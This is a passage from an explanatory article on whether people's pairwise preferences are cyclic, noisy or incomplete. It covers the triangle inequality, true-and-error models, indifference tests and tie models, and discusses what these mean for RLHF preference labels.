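For Bob's advisor, the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1. For Jim's, it is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. The inequality must hold for every trio of options in both directions around the loop, which makes 20 conditions for five options. With five options or fewer, any choice rates that meet all these conditions could come from some mixture of rankings. With six or more, the conditions are still necessary but no longer sufficient.

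| Case | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry example | 60% | 80% | 86% | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Corrected typo | 99% | 55% | 56% | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Jim's advisor | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Bob's advisor | 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Breaking the inequality does not prove that a person's preferences are cyclic, because the derivation assumes that people never choose wrongly. Bob's advisor could have the fixed ranking A, B, C and still break the inequality by choosing wrongly 10% of the time on A against B, 10% on B against C and 30% on A against C. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives a similar example with slip rates of 5%, 5% and 25%. A person with one ranking breaks the inequality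 only if their slip rate on A against C exceeds the other two rates combined. That would be odd if slips become rarer as the gap in value grows, but it could happen if A and C differ in so many ways that they are hard to compare.

Satisfying the inequality also doesn't prove that a person has rankings. Someone who tosses a coin every time satisfies it easily, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half, also satisfies it.

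### How often people break the triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues first applied the inequality to 107 earlier data sets that pooled answers from many participants. Twelve violated it, but only four did so significantly at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about five significant violations. The researchers put little weight on this result because the test assumes independent choices, and some of the studies let participants change earlier answers.

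Six of Tversky's eight participants violated the inequality, one of them significantly. The first participant, whose rates appear above, violated six of the 20 conditions, but never by more than 0.15. With 20 answers per pair, violations of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Two other studies recorded many repeated choices from each individual. One found no significant violations among five people, and the other found four among 12 gray jays choosing food.

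The researchers then ran an experiment with 18 undergraduates, this time without screening. Each student chose between pairs of gambles within three sets of five: Tversky's set with prizes adjusted for inflation, a set in which every gamble had average winnings of $8.80, and a set with prizes such as 40 movie rentals. Students saw every pair 20 times, with unrelated gambles in between.

This produced 54 sets of choices, one for each student and set of gambles. Only two violated the inequality significantly, about as many as chance would produce (two or three), and both came from the same student. In the paper's table, 36 of the 54 satisfied every condition outright, although the number given in the text is 23.

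The experiment also confirmed that raw counts of cycles are misleading. One student's answers contained 49 cyclic trios but fitted the mixture model perfectly, while one of the two sets of answers that significantly violated the model contained only 29.

To check whether the test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose true choice rates broke the inequality. The test detected 76.6% of them. But the researchers drew those rates at random from the whole range of possibilities, so the test could still miss many people with mild cycles. Michael Birnbaum has also objected that choice proportions discard the record of which answers a person gave together. The results show that mixtures of rankings can account for most of these choices, but they don't establish that people have such rankings.

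### One experiment, six verdicts

Later researchers reanalysed choices between the same gambles using Bayes factors, which compare how probable the observed choices are under two models. A significance test, by contrast, rejects transitivity only if the data depart from it by a wide margin, so it favours transitivity when each person answers only 20 times.

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, asked whether each person's choices were transitive and, if so, in what way. Some people may have one ranking and sometimes choose against it by mistake, while others move between rankings. In their estimates, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise them, most but not all people were transitive, and no single model fitted everyone. For Tversky's eight hand-picked participants, however, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations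 of transitive preference*, report that Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity in six and against the triangle inequality in three.

Ranyard and colleagues also mention newer significance tests, which put the number of people who violated the weak form at three. The verdict on these eight people therefore depends heavily on the method:

| Analysis of Tversky's data | Condition | People with evidence against it |
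|---|---|---|
| Tversky, original test | Weak | 5 of 8 |
| Iverson and Falmagne, corrected test | Weak | 1 of 8 |
| Newer significance tests, in Ranyard and colleagues | Weak | 3 of 8 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, Bayes factors | Weak | 6 of 8 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, significance test | Triangle | 1 of 8 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, Bayes factors | Triangle | 3 of 8 |

In four later experiments with similar gambles, Ranyard and colleagues report strong evidence against the weak form for just over 20% of people, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. They count evidence as strong when the Bayes factor is below 0.3, which means the choices were at least 3.3 times as probable under a model with no restrictions. This is modest evidence about any one person, but it accumulates when many people show the same pattern.

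A model's good fit to a person's choices is weak evidence about whether that person has a stable ranking. Guo (2018), in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*, tested 26 models on data from three experiments, including Tversky's. Many models fitted fairly well, whether or not they allowed cycles, and the model favoured by the Bayes factors varied across people and sets of gambles.

In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) tried to make cycles more likely by using lotteries that work like a well-known set of dice. Suppose die A shows 2, 4 and 9, die B shows 1, 6 and 8, and die C shows 3, 5 and 7, with each number equally likely. A beats B in five of the nine possible rolls, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. Anyone who always picks the die more likely to win will therefore choose in a cycle, even without making mistakes or changing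 their mind. For some of the lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of preference.

### Evidence from response times

The most direct evidence for cyclic preferences comes from how long people take to answer. People generally decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so a choice that someone makes both more often and faster is unlikely to be a slip. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues built a test on this idea that can show, under certain assumptions, which option a person prefers on average.

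The example of Jim's advisor shows how timing could help. On Monday and Friday she prefers A to B by one place in her ranking, but on Wednesday she prefers B to A by two places. If she decides faster when the gap is wider, her fastest answers will favour B, even though she picks A more often. The test would then not show that she prefers A, so it would not establish a cycle. Someone with a truly cyclic preference would not show this conflict between speed and frequency.

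Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people made 200 choices each while lying in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at every loop of options, meaning every sequence of three or more gambles that leads back to its start. In the 2023 version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report these averages across participants:

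| | 60-person experiment | 30-person experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Loops that violated weak stochastic transitivity | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Loops in which the test established every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Of those, loops with cyclic preferences | 19.2% | 13.8% |

Multiplying the last two rows suggests that the test confirmed cycles in roughly 4% of all loops in the larger experiment and 7 or 8% in the smaller one. In the remaining loops, the test either found transitive preferences or was inconclusive. Many of the most common cycles resembled Tversky's in that people accepted several small trades between prize and probability, then reversed them all in one large trade.

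Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain these cycles, even if the preferences change from one choice to the next. That conclusion depends on the link between strength of preference and speed. The proof also concerns a person's true choice rates and response times, which had to be estimated from only 12 or 20 answers to each pair under the same conditions. One person whom the researchers classify as having cyclic preferences made the three choices in the cycle 65%, 90% and 60% of the time. The last figure is 12 answers out of 20, and someone choosing at random would reach at least 12 about a quarter of the time. Different loops also share many pairs, so one unusual preference can create several cycles.

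Despite these reservations, the response times make it harder to dismiss every cycle as noise or a mixture of rankings. A minority of people probably do have cyclic preferences between some carefully spaced gambles. These experiments don't show how often people have cyclic preferences between AI responses.

### Cycles in pooled labels

In RLHF data, the labels for a set of responses usually come from several people. The mixture model works the same way mathematically if we replace each state of mind with a different labeler. If three equal groups of labelers each held one of the rankings of Jim's advisor, their pooled labels would form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent, which is Condorcet's paradox.

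People have long confused cycles in a group's combined choices with cycles in an individual's preferences. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked people to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The participants' combined choices formed a cycle, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that this is no evidence that any individual's preferences were cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that majority choices can match a cyclic rule exactly even if no participant follows it.

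A developer could apply the triangle inequality to pooled labels, but a violation would be harder to interpret than in a laboratory. The test is valid only if the labels for every pair come from the same mix of people. Suppose one team compares A with B, and everyone on it ranks the responses A, B, C. A second team compares B with C, and everyone on it ranks them B, C, A. A third compares C with A, and everyone on it ranks them C, A, B. The pooled labels will show A beating B, B beating C and C beating A 100% of the time. This is the largest possible violation of the inequality, even though every labeler has a ranking and none has made a mistake.

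The format of the data can also hide cycles within a person. Pairs taken from one ranking, like those used to train InstructGPT, cannot form a cycle, even if the labeler would have made cyclic choices when shown two responses at a time. A dataset with only two responses to each prompt also cannot contain a cycle among responses to the same prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model assigns rewards even when a pool contains a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and every pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting rewards are equal for all three responses. The model then predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, just as it would if no labeler had a preference.

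## How do repeated choices separate slips from real changes of preference?

Knowing how often a person picks A over B, B over C and A over C isn't enough to tell whether their preferences form a cycle. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, raised this objection to the work of Regenwetter and colleagues. He imagined people who answer the same three questions once in each of 100 blocks of trials. Two of his examples look almost identical if we count only the choice rates:

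| Answers within a block | Blocks, example 1 | Blocks, example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Match the ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Match the ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Opposite cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **A over B, all blocks** | 66% | 66% |
| **B over C, all blocks** | 67% | 66% |
| **A over C, all blocks** | 33% | 34% |

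Example 1 uses the same three rankings as Jim's advisor, and the answers in every block fit a ranking. In example 2, the answers don't fit a ranking in any block, yet the rates in both examples satisfy the triangle inequality.

Birnbaum therefore recommends analysing which combinations of answers each person gave. Slips can also create or hide cycles, so researchers need to know how often people slip on each question. They can estimate this by asking the question twice in the same block.

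### One question asked twice

The true and error model assumes that everyone has a true preference, which stays the same during a short block of trials, and that their answers sometimes don't match it. Suppose a share p of people prefer A to B and the rest prefer B. Everyone has the same probability e of slipping on this question, and one slip doesn't make another more likely. Each person answers twice, with other questions in between.

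Someone can choose A both times by preferring A and not slipping, or by preferring B and slipping twice:

P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

The formula for B is the same with the shares swapped:

P(B both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

A reversal requires exactly one slip, whichever option the person prefers. The slip can come on either answer, so:

P(reversal) = 2e(1 − e)

The share p has dropped out, which means that the reversal rate alone gives the error rate:

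e = [1 − √(1 − 2 × reversal rate)] / 2

The overall rate of choosing A is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Rearranging gives the share who truly prefer A:

p = (rate of choosing A − e) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose labelers in a forced choice repeat 68% of their answers and choose A 70% of the time. The reversal rate, 2e(1 − e), is 32%, so e(1 − e) is 0.16 and the slip rate e is 0.20. The share who prefer A, p, is then (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.60, or about 0.83. This is higher than the raw 70% because slips move the vote towards an even split.

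The table shows what to expect if 100 labelers answer twice, for this case and two others with the same 70% vote for A:

| True preferences and slip rate | A both times | One of each | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer A, 30% slips | 49 | 42 | 9 |
| 83% prefer A, 17% prefer B, 20% slips | 54 | 32 | 14 |
| 70% prefer A, 30% prefer B, no slips | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The second round of labels separates the three populations clearly.

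But the estimates need a lot of data. With 100 people, the 95% interval for a reversal rate of 32% runs from about 23% to 41%. Even if we knew the 70% vote exactly, e could be from 0.13 to 0.29, and p from 0.77 to 0.98.

The method can also explain why some people choose an option that is plainly worse. In Birnbaum's example, one gamble offers even chances of $95 and $12, and another offers even chances of $84 and $10. Suppose people choose the second gamble 10% of the time. If they reverse 18% of their answers when the choice is repeated, the error rate is 10%, so slips alone account for all the choices of the second gamble. The model used by Regenwetter and colleagues doesn't allow for slips, so under that model each of those choices would have to reflect a real preference.

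### Three questions and eight patterns

Comparing A, B and C in pairs takes three questions, which have eight possible sets of answers. Six match a ranking and two form a cycle. The true and error model gives each of these eight patterns a share of the true preferences, and each question its own error rate. To predict how often a set of answers will occur, we multiply each true pattern's share by the probability of the slips needed to produce those answers, then add up the results.

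Birnbaum constructed a dataset of 200 blocks to show how this can change the verdict. A beats B in 79.5% of blocks, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 59.5%. These rates satisfy the triangle inequality. The table compares the number of blocks with each set of answers to the predictions of three models:

| Answers | Constructed data | Independent answers | Rankings with slips | One cycle and one ranking, with slips |
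|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 25 | 38.7 | 49.3 | 24.6 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 71 | 55.0 | 49.3 | 70.7 |
| Ranking A, C, B | 39 | 26.8 | 30.0 | 39.8 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 24 | 38.1 | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Ranking B, A, C | 6 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 18 | 14.4 | 12.4 | 18.3 |
| Opposite cycle | 11 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| Ranking C, B, A | 6 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
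| **Chi-squared misfit** | | 26.7 | 32.9 | 0.1 |

Only the last model fits. It says that the person truly has the cyclic preference in 66% of blocks and the ranking A, C, B in the other 34%, with slip rates of 21% on A against B, 18% on B against C and 20% on A against C. The cycle appears if the person has the cyclic preference and doesn't slip, or has the ranking and slips on both questions involving C:

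0.66 × 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.34 × 0.79 × 0.18 × 0.20 ≈ 0.35

That is about 70 blocks in 200, close to the 71 in the data.

Under the model that allows only rankings, the person must choose wrongly between A and C half the time. Even then, the model predicts equal numbers of blocks for the cycle and the ranking A, B, C, but the data contain 71 blocks with the cycle and 25 with the ranking.

Birnbaum made up these numbers, so they show what the method can detect, not how people choose. One answer per question is enough in this example only because a few true patterns can fit the data. The full model has ten unknowns: three error rates and seven shares, since the eighth share follows from the other seven. One answer per question gives eight counts with a fixed total, which provide only seven independent numbers. If people answer each question twice in a block, there are 64 possible records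 and 63 independent numbers, which is enough to estimate all ten unknowns and test the fit.

### Are the answers independent, or only the slips?

In the mixture model of Regenwetter and colleagues, a person draws a new ranking for every choice. If we already know the person's overall odds of choosing each option, their first answer to a question therefore doesn't help predict their next answer to it. Birnbaum assumes instead that preferences stay the same within a block and that only the slips are independent. Under his assumptions, someone who chose A probably prefers A and will probably choose it again.

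If the answers are independent, the choice rates contain all the useful information. But many mixtures of rankings can produce the same rates, so researchers cannot work out which rankings a person holds or how often. If only the slips are independent, looking at which answers occur together can reveal the mixture.

Birnbaum compared the assumptions using data from 327 people who each answered ten questions about gambles twice. On one question, 221 people chose the safer gamble the first time and 212 the second time. If the two answers had been independent, about 146 people would have switched, but only 71 did. Independence failed by a wide margin on all ten questions. The true and error model fitted every one, with error rates of 4% to 13%.

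This result is less decisive than it looks because the data combine many people. Lasting differences between them would make repeated choices agree more often than independence predicts, even if each person drew a new preference for every choice. The true and error model also had little chance of failing, because with one question asked twice, it can fit any data in which people repeat their choice at least as often as independence predicts and switch from A to B about as often as from B to A.

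#### Evidence from individuals

The experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues provides a better test, because each of the 18 students answered every question 20 times. If a student's answers were independent and the chance of choosing each option stayed constant, the answers in rounds 1 and 20 should be as similar as those in rounds 1 and 2. Birnbaum found that for 15 of the 18 students, answers became less similar as the gap between rounds grew.

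In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), a group that includes Regenwetter, counted how often each student's answer to a question switched from one round to the next. A student who chooses A with probability θ should switch 38θ(1 − θ) times on average over 20 rounds, or 9.5 times if θ is one half. Of 540 tests, 17 (about 3%) showed a significant departure from this number, no more than chance would produce.

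Cha and colleagues also applied two tests that Birnbaum had designed to detect changes in preference. Of 108 results, 29 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about five expected by chance. They argued that the tests' false alarm rates were unknown, and that no student failed the tests on all three sets of gambles. But the false alarm rates in their own simulations were only 4.2% to 6.4%, far too low to explain 29 significant results. With only 20 answers per question, a test could also easily miss a real change in one set.

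Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, points out that the test favoured by Cha and colleagues examines each question separately, so it can miss a modest shift that affects several questions at once. Overall, the evidence suggests that many of the students' preferences drifted, but doesn't establish this for every student.

Other experiments found much larger changes. In *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) studied 136 people and found that most people's answers were not independent, while very few people had systematically cyclic preferences. In each block, people made 20 choices from each set of gambles. Eighteen people reversed all 20 answers between two blocks, and one person reversed all 60 answers across three sets. If answers were independent, the chance of reversing all 20 between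 any two given blocks would be less than one in a million.

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, asked 22 people the same questions 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Answers from 21 of them differed more between sessions that were further apart. The true and error analysis gave evidence that 14 people changed their true preferences during the study, and that seven had cyclic preferences at least part of the time.

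#### When can a preference change?

Cha and colleagues make a stronger objection to the assumption that preferences change only between blocks. Participants don't know when a block begins or ends. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, the second round of some questions started before the first round of others had finished, so it would be odd if preferences changed only between rounds.

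Without the assumption that preferences stay fixed within a block, every answer could reflect a true preference, and the model would fit any data without a single slip. Birnbaum replies to the charge that his model is untestable by noting that it keeps this assumption and can therefore fail. It would fail, for example, if someone who slipped on one question was also more likely to slip on the next. The model is therefore testable, but its estimated slip rate still depends on treating every reversal within a block as a slip.

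The two sides disagree less about transitivity itself. Cha and colleagues note that averaging several mixtures of rankings produces another mixture of rankings, so drift doesn't undermine the triangle inequality. Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for cycles in Tversky-style experiments is weak. For one set of three gambles in the 327-person study, he reports that only an estimated 1% of people had truly cyclic preferences.

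### Error rates in a later experiment

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied the method to the lotteries modelled on the well-known set of dice. In the original experiment, 100 people chose between lotteries in 11 sets of three and answered every question twice. Between the two rounds, they also ranked the lotteries in each set.

The estimated error rates for the 33 questions ranged from 0 to 41% and averaged about 17%. Some of these estimates are very imprecise. For instance, the 95% interval for the highest runs from 19% to 46%.

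For eight of the 11 sets, the model fitted significantly better when it allowed cyclic preferences. The strongest evidence came from three sets in which many people chose in the same direction around the loop:

| Set | Error rates on the three questions | People who gave this cycle twice | Estimated share who truly had it (95% interval) | Misfit (1% cutoff: 79.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26%, 10%, 12% | 26 of 100 | 51% (40–62%) | 156.3 |
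| 7 | 20%, 12%, 27% | 12 of 100 | 34% (19–52%) | 67.9 |
| 10 | 10%, 11%, 24% | 17 of 100 | 38% (24–59%) | 66.3 |

The estimated shares are much larger than the shares of people who gave the cycle twice, because giving it twice takes six answers in a row without a slip. At the error rates for set 10, someone who truly had the cyclic preference would do so only 37% of the time.

These cycles ran in the opposite direction to those expected of people who always pick the lottery more likely to win. On average across all 11 sets, an estimated 18% of people had this cyclic preference, and 11% had the expected one.

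Sets 7 and 10 provide more convincing evidence for cycles than set 4, which appears to provide the best evidence but which the model fits badly. In set 4, 59 people's choices formed the cycle in the first round, compared with 39 in the second. The model predicts equal numbers apart from chance, because it assumes that true preferences stay the same. Ranking the lotteries between rounds may have changed some people's minds. The model also estimates that 37% of people had the opposite cyclic preference, with an interval from 0 to 52%, although nobody gave those answers in the first round. The model fits sets 7 and 10 acceptably.

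### Where the estimates can go wrong

The true and error model requires every error rate to be below one half, because otherwise two explanations would fit the same data. In the worked example, 83% of people preferred A and 20% of answers were slips. If instead 17% preferred A and 80% of answers were slips, the choice and reversal rates would be the same.

The model also counts any change of mind within a block as a slip. Suppose nobody slips, but between the two answers 10% of people switch from preferring A to preferring B, and another 10% switch the other way. The reversal rate is then 20%, and the estimated error rate is about 11%.

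Mistakes that last for a whole block have the opposite effect. Someone who misunderstands the instructions may give the same wrong answer both times, and the model will treat that answer as a true preference. This could explain some of the complete reversals between blocks.

Memory can hide slips too. Suppose the true error rate is 20%, but people remember and copy their first answer 30% of the time. The reversal rate falls from 32% to 22.4%, and the estimated error rate falls to about 13%. If 70% of the votes are for A, the estimated share of people who prefer A drops from 83% to 77%.

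The basic model assumes that everyone has the same error rate on a given question, which is often unrealistic. Birnbaum divided the 327 people into 183 who reversed at most one of their ten answers and 144 who reversed more. Estimated error rates were 0% to 4% in the first group and 9% to 32% in the second. He formed the groups by counting reversals, so some gap was inevitable. But he also cites an earlier analysis that favoured a model with different error rates for different people.

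Finally, the model does not allow for indifference. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 labelers preferred A and the other 60 tossed a coin. If they all answered twice, on average 55 would choose A twice, 15 would choose B twice, and 30 would choose one of each. The true and error model fits these numbers perfectly, with an error rate of 18% and 82% of people preferring A. It implies that 18 people prefer B, although nobody does.

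Asking each person a third time might expose this mistake, but adding more labelers would not. The fitted model predicts that about 44.5 people will choose A all three times, while the true average is 47.5. Even if researchers detected this gap, they could not be sure that indifference caused it, because a mixture of careful and very careless labelers would produce almost the same answers.

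## When does a forced choice hide indifference?

People can lack a preference for quite different reasons, and a forced choice hides all of them.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to tell their manager that they are burned out. Answer A is a short message, ready to send. Answer B explains the user's options and where each might lead. One labeler might value the answers equally. Another might find A slightly better, but only if they looked carefully enough to notice the difference. A third might find A more practical and B more informative but be unable to say which matters more, which economists call an incomplete preference. A fourth might have no view about what makes a good answer here, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. If the form requires a choice, all four will pick A or B, and their labels will look the same as those from labelers with a clear preference.

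A developer can give either answer to someone who values answers A and B equally, but someone who can't compare them sees advantages in each and might want A on a busy day and B on a quiet one.

### Improving one of the answers

Eliaz and Ok argued in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006) that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecision by looking at a person's choices. If someone is indifferent between two options, anything they prefer to one they must also prefer to the other. An easy test is to improve one option slightly and see whether the person now chooses it over the other.

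Let A+ be answer A with a clumsy sentence corrected, so that everyone prefers A+ to A. A labeler who values A and B equally must prefer A+ to B. An undecided labeler might still be unable to choose between A+ and B, because the correction doesn't help them decide whether practicality matters more than information.

Suppose answer A scores 8 for practicality and 4 for information, while answer B scores 4 and 8. The correction raises both of A's scores by half a point. An indifferent labeler gives the two qualities equal weight. An undecided labeler thinks practicality deserves between 30% and 70% of the weight, and prefers an answer only if it scores higher at every weight in that range.

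| Weight on practicality | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 6.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

At equal weights, A and B tie, and A+ beats both. For the undecided labeler, A+ beats A at every weight but still loses to B when practicality gets only 30% of the weight. The correction would have to add more than 1.6 points for A+ to beat B there too.

A difference between two answers can also remain too small to notice after one of them is slightly improved. Suppose a labeler notices only gaps of more than 1 point, and values A at 6.0 and B at 6.8. Raising A by 1.2 points makes it noticeably better than before, but not noticeably better than B. An improvement of more than 2 points would always make A noticeably better than B, because B can be at most 1 point ahead of A without the labeler noticing. However, a labeler who is unsure enough about the weights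 can remain unable to compare the answers even after much larger improvements.

The test doesn't separate people who can't compare the answers from people who have no view, since both may keep choosing arbitrarily between A+ and B. People may also choose the wrong answer by mistake, so a researcher would need to ask each question several times.

### Paying to postpone a choice

A small payment for choosing now can replace the improvement. Someone who is indifferent loses nothing by choosing now, so even a tiny payment should persuade them. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, used this reasoning to rule out indifference when people give up the payment to postpone their choice.

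Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested the idea with choices between lotteries and sure amounts of money. Participants could postpone a choice to a later session at a small cost, and enough of them did that the researchers concluded preferences were significantly incomplete. But paying to wait doesn't prove that someone cannot compare the options today, because a person who slightly prefers the lottery might also pay if they expect to feel differently next week.

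*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compares people who had to choose with people who could defer at a small cost, and finds that the second group's choices were generally more consistent. We would expect this if forcing people to choose between incomparable options causes contradictions. It would also happen if people deferred the questions on which they were most likely to make a mistake.

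Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say that they could not rank two options. More than 1,300 participants compared gambles online, with prizes that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank the gambles, report indifference, or skip the comparison because they did not know which they preferred. The researchers used each participant's rankings to predict their choice on a question they never saw, and paid them according to the prediction. A careless ranking could therefore reduce their payment, while a skipped question had no effect on the prediction.

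In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they could not rank the gambles, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. When the options were made more complex and ambiguous, 76% of people said so at least once. Chatbot answers differ in many more ways than simple gambles do, so the 3% figure is probably a poor estimate of how often people cannot rank them.

When the same people answered the questions as forced choices, they violated transitivity far more often, and indifference and incompleteness explained about a third of the violations. Also, 95% of people reversed at least one clear preference between the two formats. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as a sign of incomplete preferences that people did not report. Slips could produce a similar figure, though. If people answer 30 questions twice and slip on 5% of answers, about 95% of them will reverse at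 least one answer. Reversals were most common on the questions whose options others most often said they could not rank, but hard questions may also cause more slips.

### Choosing differently on purpose

People sometimes give conflicting answers deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. In one part, they repeated each question at intervals without warning. In another, they asked each question three times in a row and told the students in advance that they would. One randomly selected choice from these two parts determined what each student won.

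| | Repeats spread out, no warning | Repeats in a row, announced |
|---|---|---|
| Students who varied their answer to at least one question | 90% | 71% |
| Share who varied on each hard question | 39–51% | 33–48% |
| Share who varied on each other question | 0–6% | 0–6% |

The hard questions had no obviously better option. In one, students chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a safer lottery that paid between 32 and 56. When students answered a hard question three times in a row, they took a median of seven seconds the first time and two seconds on each repeat. Two seconds is about the time needed to move the mouse, so they were probably not reconsidering the question.

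Students could also pay one token (five cents) to have a computer toss a coin for them. Twenty-nine percent did so at least once. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a coin toss, because they could pick either lottery for free.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the students why they had varied their answers to consecutive questions. Of the 52 students who had varied, 41 said they did it deliberately, six said they changed their minds, and one cited indifference. Most of the 41 mentioned hedging or the riskiness of the options. This is only partial evidence against indifference, because the coders classed as deliberate one answer that an indifferent or undecided person could also give: "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

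The announcement may also have encouraged students to vary their answers. Even so, half of the 26 students in a follow-up varied their choices when the prizes were ten times larger. In two more follow-ups, 34% varied their choices between payments at different dates, and 42% varied their choices about how to divide money with others.

*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the basic result. Conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries explained why people varied their choices, but task difficulty did not. This suggests that many people vary their answers because each option is better in some way.

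A labeler has no lottery winnings to hedge, but might still choose each response once if the same pair comes up twice. The true and error model would treat the switch as an error, even though it was deliberate.

### How many reversals can indifference explain?

If indifference causes someone's reversals, then treating the options they switch between as tied should reveal a consistent ranking. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) tested this in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* with 308 people, who chose five times from each of 15 sets of two to four lotteries. Thirty-four people followed a single ranking without ties in all 75 decisions. Another 46 followed a single ranking in every decision once it could include ties.

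That leaves 228 people whose choices did not fit any ranking, with or without ties. The test was strict, because a single slip could create a false tie that contradicted the person's other choices. Some people were also still learning how to decide. The share who followed a strict ranking within a round of 15 decisions rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last, without any feedback. Indifference therefore explains some people's reversals, but probably not most of the inconsistency in this experiment.

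### Non-attitudes or bad questions?

Philip Converse based his account of non-attitudes partly on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers were only weakly correlated over time, but the correlation was about as strong over four years as over two. If opinions had been drifting, the correlation should have been weaker over the longer period. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random.

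Christopher Achen challenged this conclusion in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He argued that most people had stable attitudes, which vague questions measured badly. To see how this could work, suppose that each answer combines an underlying attitude with an independent error, and that the questions are equally reliable each time. If attitudes change step by step, the three correlations give the reliability of the answers:

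reliability = (correlation 1956–58 × correlation 1958–60) / correlation 1956–60

If all three correlations were 0.4, the reliability would be 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.4. Dividing any of the correlations by the reliability gives 1, which means that the underlying attitudes did not change. Using such corrections, Achen found that attitudes were far more stable than the raw answers. The errors were only weakly related to people's education and interest in politics, so he attributed them to the questions.

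Achen showed that unstable answers do not prove a lack of opinion, but his method can't rule one out either. Someone who answers at random has the same chance of giving each answer every time they are asked, so his model assigns them a stable attitude near the middle of the scale, with large errors. Repeated answers alone therefore cannot settle the dispute between Achen and Converse. Ghafouri and colleagues side with Converse when they interpret most of the contradictory scores in PRISM as a lack of real preference.

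### A model that allows ties

If labelers can report ties, a developer needs a model that predicts them. Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967 by adding a tie parameter, θ, to the Bradley-Terry model. If d is A's reward minus B's, the probabilities are:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(−d))

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(d))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) / [(1 + θ exp(−d)) × (1 + θ exp(d))]

The parameter θ is at least 1, and larger values produce more ties. When θ = 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the other two formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry.

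In one interpretation of the model, labelers perceive the reward difference with random error and name a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds ln θ. Suppose that 50 of 100 labelers choose A, 20 choose B and 30 report a tie. These results fit θ = 2 and a reward difference of d = ln 2, or about 0.69, since 1/(1 + 2 × ½) is 50% and 1/(1 + 2 × 2) is 20%. If a forced choice had split the ties evenly, A would have won 65 to 35, and the Bradley-Terry model would have estimated the difference at 0.62. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that ignoring ties in this way always shrinks non-zero reward differences.

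The model works best when labelers report ties because two responses seem about equally good. With θ = 2, for example, the predicted share of ties for a pair peaks at one third, when the rewards are equal. Labelers who can't compare two very different answers might report ties much more often. The model also treats all labelers alike. No finite values of d and θ fit the earlier story of indifference, in which a tie option would produce 60 ties and no votes for B.

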